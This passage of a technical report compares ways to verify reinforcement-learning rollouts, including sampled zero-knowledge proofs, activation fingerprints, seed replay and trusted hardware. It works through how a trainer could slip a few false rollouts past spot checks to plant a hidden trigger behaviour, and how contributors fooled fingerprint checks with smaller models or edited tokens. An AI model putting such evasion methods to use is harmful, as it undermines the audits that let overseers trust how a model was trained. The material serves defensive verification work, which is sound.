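The formula does not include the total number of rollouts, so 459 checks spread over a whole run are enough to detect 1% tampering even if the run has 300 updates with 4,096 rollouts each, or about 1.2 million rollouts. At Solberg's speed for Qwen2.5-32B, 459 proofs of 8,192-token rollouts would take about 19 GPU-hours and cost under $50, compared with about $130,000 for proving every rollout. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because Solberg proved two such rollouts together, and rollouts from different updates use different weights.

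Spot checks do not reduce the work of committing to the weights, because the auditor might pick a rollout from any version. At FlashProve's rate, committing to 300 versions of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 16 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 459 proofs.

Random checks work well against a seller of rollouts who secretly uses a smaller model to save money, because the seller has to cheat often to save much. If half of the rollouts are false, seven random checks will catch the seller with probability 99%. A trainer who wants to steer the model can do so with far fewer false rollouts, which random checks are more likely to miss.

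### Rare tampering

Suppose a trainer puts one false rollout among the 4,096 in each update, and the auditor checks 41 of them, or 1%, at random. The auditor has a 1% chance of catching the false rollout in any given update, and a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of catching at least one over 200 updates. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the chance reaches 50% only after 69 updates, so the model may have learned a lot from false rollouts before the auditor finds one.

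The result depends on the number of false rollouts in the whole run and the share that the auditor checks:

| False rollouts in the run | 1% checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If an auditor checks a random 1% of rollouts, a trainer who needs only ten false ones would escape detection nine times out of ten. To catch a single false rollout with probability 99%, the auditor would have to check 99% of all rollouts, which saves almost no work.

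Proving only a random sample of the tokens in each selected rollout makes tampering even harder to detect. If the trainer changed one digit in an 8,000-token answer, a proof of a random 1% of the tokens has a 1% chance of covering the change. If the rollout also has only a 1% chance of being selected, the auditor has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Each selected rollout therefore needs a proof of every token.

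*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses a similar weakness in checks of ordinary training. A trainer could join parts of several training runs and present them as one, leaving discrepancies only at the joins. Random sampling would probably miss them, so the paper recommends low-compute tests on every segment. For rollouts, an auditor could likewise combine a low-compute test of all of them, such as recomputation, with proofs of a few.

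They also describe a defence that does not work for reinforcement learning. When all the training data exists beforehand, an auditor can require a random order, which defeats attacks that depend on a carefully chosen order. Rollouts are generated during training by the current version of the model, so nobody can shuffle them in advance.

### Can a few false rollouts change the model?

GRPO's formula gives a rough estimate of how far honest training pushes a trait by chance. Suppose the trait, such as praise for a particular company, appears in a share q of honest rollouts and has no effect on their scores. Suppose also, as a simplification, that a single logit controls it. A rollout with advantage A pushes that logit by A × (1 − q) if it has the trait and by −A × q if it does not. In an honest batch of 4,096, the total push is zero on average, with a standard deviation of at most √(4,096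 × q × (1 − q)). For a trait that appears in one rollout out of 1,000, this limit is about 2 per update and about 29 over 200 updates.

Now suppose the trainer finds a prompt for which all 16 honest answers are wrong and replaces one of them with a right answer that has the trait. The honest group would have contributed nothing to the update. With the replacement, the right answer has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, and the total push on the logit is also about 3.87. Because the trainer always pushes in the same direction, 22 such rollouts move the logit by about three standard deviations. An auditor who checks 1% of all rollouts has only a 20% chance of finding any of the 22.

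A common trait is harder to steer. If 10% of honest rollouts have it, the random pushes are much larger, and the trainer would need about 210 false rollouts for the same effect. The auditor would then have an 88% chance of catching at least one. Spot checks are therefore weakest against behaviour that honest rollouts rarely contain and so rarely counteract, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase.

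This is a toy calculation. In a real model, the same weights affect many behaviours, and a shift of three standard deviations may or may not be visible in the model's answers. *Hail to the Thief* supports the premise that foreign completions can change what GRPO teaches, but not these numbers. Baker and colleagues also warn that malicious training data could create hidden behaviours that safety tests miss, but they do not measure how much data this would take. Until someone measures it for the training method in question, an auditor should not assume that a tampered share below 0.1% is harmless.

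### Checking influential rollouts more often

The auditor can make rare tampering riskier by checking rollouts in proportion to the size of their advantage. The average size is at most 1, so with the same 41 checks per update, the auditor would pick the lone right answer with a probability of at least 3.9% instead of 1%. The chance of catching at least one of the 22 false rollouts rises from 20% to 58%. With one false rollout in each of 200 updates, the chance rises from 87% to over 99.9%. The trainer also gains less from concentrating its influence in a few rollouts, because the auditor is more likely to check them.

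However, the auditor cannot rely on advantages alone. Suppose the one right answer in a group has a trait that the trainer dislikes, and the trainer replaces it with a wrong answer. All 16 answers now score 0, so every advantage is zero and a purely proportional rule would never check the group, even though the replacement removed the right answer's influence on training.

A reasonable compromise is to choose half of the checks uniformly and half by advantage. The auditor then has about a 2.4% chance of picking the influential false answer and a 0.5% chance of picking the one that removes its group's training signal. The trainer must commit to the scores along with the tokens, and the proof for a selected rollout should cover its score. Otherwise, the trainer could understate the advantages of false rollouts to avoid checks, then use different advantages in the update.

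Advantage is also an imperfect measure of influence, because two rollouts with the same advantage can have gradients of very different sizes. Gradients would be a better measure, but an auditor without the weights would need proof that the trainer had reported the gradients correctly.

### Sampling inside the training computation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply random checks to the training computation itself. They designed their system for pre-training dense models. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, and it uses existing text. A dense model uses all its weights for every token.

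Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a detailed description of the training procedure, which can remain secret. During training, its software hashes six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the attention output. Devices that the auditor trusts also hash the data sent between machines, so the trainer cannot simply make up a consistent record of a computation it never ran.

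The auditor later picks a step, a table and some random entries. The trainer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the computation, and proves that each selected entry matches the earlier hash and follows from the committed inputs. The proof works directly with the BF16 and 32-bit numbers that the chips used. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding with integer equations. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

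The usual shortcut for checking matrix products, which combines rows and columns at random, does not work on these numbers. It changes the order of the additions, so rounding would make correct results fail the check. The prover instead recomputes individual entries chosen at random. With 4,605 entries, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of a table is 10⁻²⁰.

A threshold of 1% is too coarse for rollouts. If the trainer falsifies the activations at one position of an 8,192-token rollout, it changes only one in every 8,192 table entries, and 4,605 random checks have a 57% chance of missing the change. A change to a single logit would almost always go undetected. Even if the auditor checks most of the forward pass by random sampling, the proof should check the final logits and the draw completely.

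The estimated overhead for the trainer is 2–10% for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of it comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for 8,192 tokens. The slowdown could therefore exceed 10% for long reasoning rollouts. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5–1.5%.

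The proofs add only about 0.33%, because the plan includes so few of them. In a run of 100,000 steps, the auditor would request 10 proofs of a complete step, each taking about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and 10,600 smaller proofs of single operations or layers. The plan could therefore easily miss rare tampering. If the trainer swapped in different weights at a single step, there would be only a 0.01% chance that one of the ten complete proofs covered that step. There would be about a 10% chance that a smaller proof included part of that step, but most of the smaller proofs would not check the weight change. Sampling is safer for rollouts than for updates, because one false update can change the model in any way the trainer likes.

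Nobody has yet built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated even for a transformer with a million parameters.

### What the plan leaves open for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is open problem 11, labelled OP-11, because the trainer cannot commit to the training text beforehand. The entry asks for five additions:

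- a commitment to the seed of every rollout and to the sampling settings
- a proof that each stored rollout is the text that the committed policy and seed produce
- a commitment to the frozen reference model, if the training method penalises moving away from one
- a commitment to the scoring rule or, if another model does the scoring, to that model and its own training
- a check of clipping, the rule by which some methods ignore a token whose probability has changed too much

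They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers and no second model needs its own proof.

OP-11 correctly identifies what the proof must cover, but it includes the seeds in the description that the trainer commits to at the start. Committing to the seeds this early is safe only if the trainer proves every update exactly, so a sampled audit still needs a new random value from an outside source for every batch.

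### A 500,000-fold overhead or 10%?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate, from Baker and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things.

Baker and colleagues compared zkLLM with the ordinary use of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on the same type of GPU. Without proofs, the GPU generated 668 tokens per second. Like *DiFR*, they treated zkLLM's 803-second proof as covering one token, which gives

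668 × 803 ≈ 536,000

or roughly 500,000 times as much computation. Dividing by the 2,048 tokens that the proof actually covers reduces the ratio to about 260. It is also a ratio for running a finished model, not for training one, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call it a training overhead.

The 2–10%, by contrast, is mainly the extra work during training that makes later checks possible. A complete-step proof costs about $14,000 by their estimate, while an average step of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps costs $1,000, so proving every step would cost about 14 times as much as the training, even though each proof checks only a sample of the entries. Most of the apparent improvement comes from correcting the token count and proving less, so we can infer little from it about how much faster proofs have become.

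### Proving the result instead of the history

An auditor who cares only about how the finished model behaves may not need proofs of the rollouts. Xia and colleagues distinguish proofs of each training step from proofs that a finished model reaches a certain result on the auditor's inputs. The work required for the second kind does not depend on the number of training steps.

*zkLLMPoT* follows this approach. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values, and the trainer later proves the committed model's result on the auditor's texts. The measure could be how well the model predicts specialist text, how its performance differs between two groups, or how much probability it gives to refusing harmful requests. The trainer can also prove that the model improved on an earlier committed version. The proof does not cover the training history.

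Such a certificate can replace a proof of training when the claim concerns performance. A buyer who wants to know whether a medical model predicts medical text well doesn't need to know where its rollouts came from. But the certificate can't show how the model was trained. A model trained on a competitor's answers could pass the same test as one trained only on its own, and so could a model whose training exceeded a treaty's limit on reinforcement learning. *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

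Like spot checks, tests of the finished model can easily miss rare events. If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random test prompts have only a 1% chance of revealing it. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can test for it directly, but a trainer who planted one would choose something hard to guess.

Because *zkLLMPoT* only scores supplied texts, it cannot certify a mathematics test in which the model writes its own solutions. Proving that a model solves 80% of an auditor's problems would require proving how the model generated each answer, including the random draws. This is the same kind of proof that training rollouts would need, but for perhaps a few hundred answers instead of a million.

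An auditor can combine the outcome test with the spot checks by requiring the tested model to match the last commitment in the training chain. The trainer then cannot submit a clean model for one and a different model for the other.

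## Checks that avoid zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights can check a rollout by running the model over it and comparing the results. In projects that buy rollouts from strangers, the trainer already does this, because the contributors hold the weights anyway.

### How INTELLECT-2 checks its contributors

For INTELLECT-2, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on outside contributors' rollouts, each contributor downloads the latest policy version and compares its hash with a published one. The contributor then generates rollouts and attaches activation fingerprints, short digests of the model's internal values. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed these fingerprints to tolerate the small numerical differences between chips. The check works as follows:

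1. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software takes the final hidden state, the list of activations that the output head turns into logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers.
2. It selects the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values.
3. It encodes their positions and values together as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.
4. A trusted validator runs one forward pass over the finished rollout, finds its own 128 largest numbers, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
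5. The validator compares the results with its own numbers. The rollout fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size) differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

For example, suppose the three largest values are 3, 8 and 2, at positions 4, 9 and 6. Modulo 11, the polynomial 6x² + 6 gives these values at these positions, so the contributor can send three coefficients instead of three positions and three values. At any other position, the polynomial gives an arbitrary value, which usually counts as a mismatch.

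The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. When Ong and colleagues compared generation with recomputation at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers and 91.5% of all 4,096.

They found no false alarms and no missed cheats in their main tests. Across two types of graphics processor and three implementations of attention, at most 28 exponents differed in an honest run. At least 125 differed when one model generated the text and another validated it, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and that validators could check rollouts up to 100 times faster than contributors generated them.

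Reinforcement learning is harder than these test cases because consecutive policy versions are nearly identical. Ong and colleagues warn that small gradient updates are difficult to detect, so a contributor who keeps using version 40 after version 41 is released might pass. INTELLECT-2 can tolerate this because it trains on slightly old rollouts anyway, but an auditor who must identify the exact version would need a finer comparison.

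In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues provide some evidence that a finer comparison could work. They summed the differences between complete sets of logits for three-token texts. Honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9, while one fine-tuning step produced a difference of at least 471. A reinforcement-learning update may change the model less than the step they tested.

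### Why a fingerprint is not enough

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a contributor who writes a text with a small model, runs the correct model over it in one fast pass, and submits the genuine fingerprints. The fingerprints show only that the correct model processed the text, which it could also do with text that a person typed.

INTELLECT-2 therefore has two further tests. The stopping test requires a rollout either to reach the length limit or to finish with an end marker that had a probability above 0.1. This test is rough, because an honest rollout that draws an end marker with probability 0.05 fails, while a contributor can deliberately stop wherever the marker has a probability of 0.15 and still pass, although the model would have continued 85% of the time.

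The other test uses the probabilities that the correct model assigns to the submitted tokens. Most of these are close to 1 when the correct model wrote the text, but a second cluster appears near 0 when a smaller model wrote it, because the text then contains tokens that the correct model would rarely have picked. The test can expose a contributor who replaces the whole model, but it would probably miss the edited answer to "Is 91 prime?", in which the least likely token had a probability of 0.30.

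A cheat can also adjust the probabilities to look normal. In one experiment in *DiFR*, the attacker ran Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits and lowered the temperature until the average log-probability of the tokens matched that of the original model. Detectors based on that average then did little better than chance.

### Grail proofs

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes another project that trains a model on strangers' rollouts, and reports that contributors did exploit this gap. The project's fingerprint, the grail proof, is smaller than TOPLOC's. For each token the validator asks about, the contributor's software takes the 32 largest numbers in the hidden state and converts each to a whole number between −15 and 15 on a logarithmic scale. It then multiplies each by a random whole number between −127 and 127 and adds up the products. The sum fits in 4 bytes. The validator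 recomputes it at 16 positions and allows for small rounding differences.

Templar Research puts the security of this check at about 148 bits. There are 121,921 possible sums, of which at most 201 fall within the tolerance, so a random guess succeeds 0.16% of the time. The chance of guessing correctly at all 16 positions is

(201 / 121,921)¹⁶ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴⁸

This calculation assumes that the cheat guesses blindly, every sum is equally likely, and the 16 guesses are independent. The sums are not equally likely, because a sum of 32 random terms is usually close to zero. Its standard deviation is at most about 6,250, so a cheat who always answers zero would be right at least 1.3% of the time. That reduces the figure to about 100 bits, which is still far too many to guess.

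The assumption that cheaters guess blindly matters more. Every contributor has the correct weights and can compute the correct sums for any text, so the 148 bits are no evidence of where the text came from. Templar Research saw two such attacks soon after launch. Some contributors generated text with a smaller model and used the correct one only for the fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of a rollout to insert the answer, which made the rollouts much shorter because the model no longer needed to reason.

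In response, Templar Research added a test of the token probabilities, mainly their 10th percentile, over both the whole rollout and its opening. It had tried several other statistics, including a measure of how clearly the probabilities form two clusters, and found most of them too noisy. The new test sometimes flags genuine rollouts, so the system bans a contributor only when a large share of the rollouts it checks fail. A contributor who edits only a few rollouts could stay below that limit. The trainer also uses each batch while the validators are still checking it, so a false rollout can affect one round of training, which lasts about six minutes, before any ban.

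### Replaying the draw from a shared seed

If the contributor has to use an agreed seed, the validator can check the draw itself instead of looking for suspicious probabilities. The seed must come from a source that the contributor cannot influence, just as in a full proof. The validator then

1. runs one forward pass over the prompt and the rollout to get the logits at every position
2. computes the random numbers from the seed
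3. draws its own token at each position, given the submitted text up to that point
4. measures how far each submitted token was from winning the draw.

In the earlier Gumbel-max example, token B won with a score of −0.24 against −0.70 for token A. If the rollout contains A, the gap is about 0.45. A gap of zero means the tokens match, and a very small gap could come from rounding. Because the validator always continues from the submitted text, one mismatch does not affect the checks at later positions.

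*DiFR* tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using ordinary floating-point software. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The validator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. The table shows how well this comparison separated honest from altered runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from two types of graphics processor. Each value is the chance that an altered batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

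| Alteration | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. Seed replay also caught the attacker who adjusted the temperature of the compressed model. The contributor does no extra work, and according to Rinberg and colleagues, reprocessing finished text is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it.

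These results concern changes that affect a whole run. A trainer who changes one digit in an answer is much harder to catch. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, so a rollout of 8,192 tokens would contain almost one such token on average. A changed digit with a gap below 1.9 therefore does not stand out. Another four tokens in 10,000 fell outside the validator's own top-p or top-k selection, which is a further reason to turn those settings off.

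The tolerance also depends on the software. When *DiFR* generated text honestly with Hugging Face's library and checked it with vLLM, the average gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.06. When it compressed the weights to 4 bits and used vLLM for both steps, the gap was 0.05. A threshold loose enough to accept honest text from either program would therefore also accept text from the 4-bit model. The auditor and trainer need to agree on the generation software before the run.

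Rinberg and colleagues use seed replay to stop a hacked server from hiding stolen weights in its answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut the data an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. This is strong protection for a terabyte of weights, but a dishonest trainer exploits the same freedom to choose between tokens and may need only a few such choices.

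### Opening random paths through the activations

Anchuri and colleagues designed a check that, unlike the earlier ones, does not require the verifier to rerun the model. The prover runs the model and commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks one number in the output at random, and the prover reveals that number, the activations in the preceding layer that produced it, and the weights that connect them. After checking the arithmetic, the verifier picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

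For Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, excluding the time to run the model, and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to make a proof on the same machine. The commitment method's proof is about 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB with the weights that a verifier without a copy of the model needs, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

The speed depends on a statistical assumption, which Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations differ in many places. A random path through the activations will then probably include a difference. They tested this on two versions of Llama-2-7B and found measurable differences in every layer. They then tried to forge activations for the chat version by gradient descent, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

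Tampering with a single activation is much harder to detect. One random path finds a single false value in a layer of width N with a probability of at most 1/N. For a width of 4,096, a 99% chance of detection takes about 19,000 paths. Checking that many paths reveals about 99% of the weights leading into that layer, so the auditor practically receives the model. Anchuri and colleagues state that the method is not zero-knowledge and leave security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

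*TensorCommitments* (2026) starts from a similar idea. It binds hidden states and blocks of weights to short commitments, so an auditor can check a run with a few proofs instead of replaying it.

Like TOPLOC, random paths accept any text that the trainer later runs through the correct model. Pal and colleagues suggest closing this kind of gap with a zero-knowledge proof of the sampling step alone. This proof would take little computation for a long rollout, but it would start from logits that the random paths had checked only statistically.

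One of Pal and colleagues' protocols hides three test tokens with known logits in an encrypted prompt, so the company running the model cannot treat them differently from the other tokens. Another, called logit fingerprinting with noise, was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B when they ran it with SIGMA, a system for computing on private data. Both protocols suit a customer who wants to keep a prompt secret from the company, but they assume the weights are public.

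### Exact recomputation and trusted hardware

Seed replay needs a tolerance only because floating-point results vary. If the trainer generates the rollouts with exact integer arithmetic, an auditor with the weights can recompute every token and reject the rollout at the first mismatch. *DiFR* notes that floating-point software can also give identical results if it always adds numbers in the same order on the same type of chip.

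Exact recomputation gives the auditor as much certainty as a full proof and costs far less. Solberg's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model over the text. Recomputing every rollout in the earlier example of 300 updates, with 4,096 rollouts of 8,192 tokens each, would therefore cost about $3,000, compared with $130,000 for proving them.

A company may allow such a check only on its own premises. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server with isolated hardware and software, which could keep the weights on site. Both the auditor and the company would have to trust the server, since it could give the auditor false results or leak the company's weights.

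A recomputation also convinces only the auditor and people who trust the auditor, unless others can repeat it. *VeriLLM* (2025) lets any network participant perform the check by recording commitments publicly and settling disputes on a blockchain, with about 1% verification overhead. For rollouts, someone would also have to keep every policy version, whereas INTELLECT-2's relay servers keep only the last five.

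Trusted hardware avoids recomputation and proofs. A secure chip runs a program in an isolated area and signs a statement that identifies the program, using a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program includes the model, the seed rule and the sampler, the signature also covers the sampling. But anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements, and the trainer has physical access to the chip.

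Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a software version of this idea to check weight updates, which most of the other methods leave out. Their system fingerprints the weights at every step and occasionally replays a step to check that the result matches. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most a factor of 1.19. The fast version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify it, which is a weak basis for auditing a hostile trainer.

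*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an agreement between rival states should rely on tamper-evident records of AI workloads rather than on hardware that both sides trust. It calls for records of individual workloads because totals, such as the computing power used for training, reveal little about whether a state followed detailed rules.

### Choosing between these checks and full proofs

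The choice depends mainly on who may hold the weights and who has to be convinced.

| Method | Who must hold the weights | Main assumption | Cost | Is the draw checked? | Can an outsider be convinced later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC with token tests | generator and checker | false text contains unusually unlikely tokens | generation about 1% slower; one forward pass to check | only statistically | only with the weights |
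| Grail proof with token tests | generator and checker | the same | 4 bytes per checked token; one forward pass to check | only statistically | only with the weights |
| Seed replay | generator and checker | honest seed; rounding noise is small and known | one forward pass to check | yes, within a tolerance | with the weights, the seed and similar software |
| Exact recomputation | generator and checker | honest seed | special generation software; one forward pass to check | yes, exactly | with the weights and the seed |
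| Random activation paths | generator, but each proof reveals some weights | different outputs mean widespread differences in activations | 5.8 ms to commit; 1.7–3.4 MB per proof | no | yes, if the path was chosen fairly |
| Trusted hardware | generator's chip | honest manufacturer; nobody extracts the key | small compared with a proof | yes, if the signed program includes it | yes, if the outsider trusts the manufacturer |
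| Full zero-knowledge proof | trainer only | honest seed; standard cryptography | at least 12 times the compute for generation (Qwen3-32B) | yes, exactly | yes |

The main argument for the lighter checks is that an auditor with the weights can afford to examine every rollout. Recomputing the whole run costs $3,000, which would pay for proofs of only about one rollout in 45. If the trainer had planted 22 false rollouts, as in the earlier example of steering a rare trait, proving a random sample of that size would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one, while exact recomputation would catch all 22. A project with open weights, or a company that lets an inspector work on its premises, therefore has little reason to pay for full proofs.

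Full proofs are most valuable when the people who need convincing are not allowed to see the weights and do not trust anyone who has seen them. Two rival states could be in this position. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international rules on technologies with serious side effects have historically depended on technical verification, and that agreements without it are merely declarations. A proof file also remains valid after the trainer deletes the old weights, and many inspectors can check it independently.
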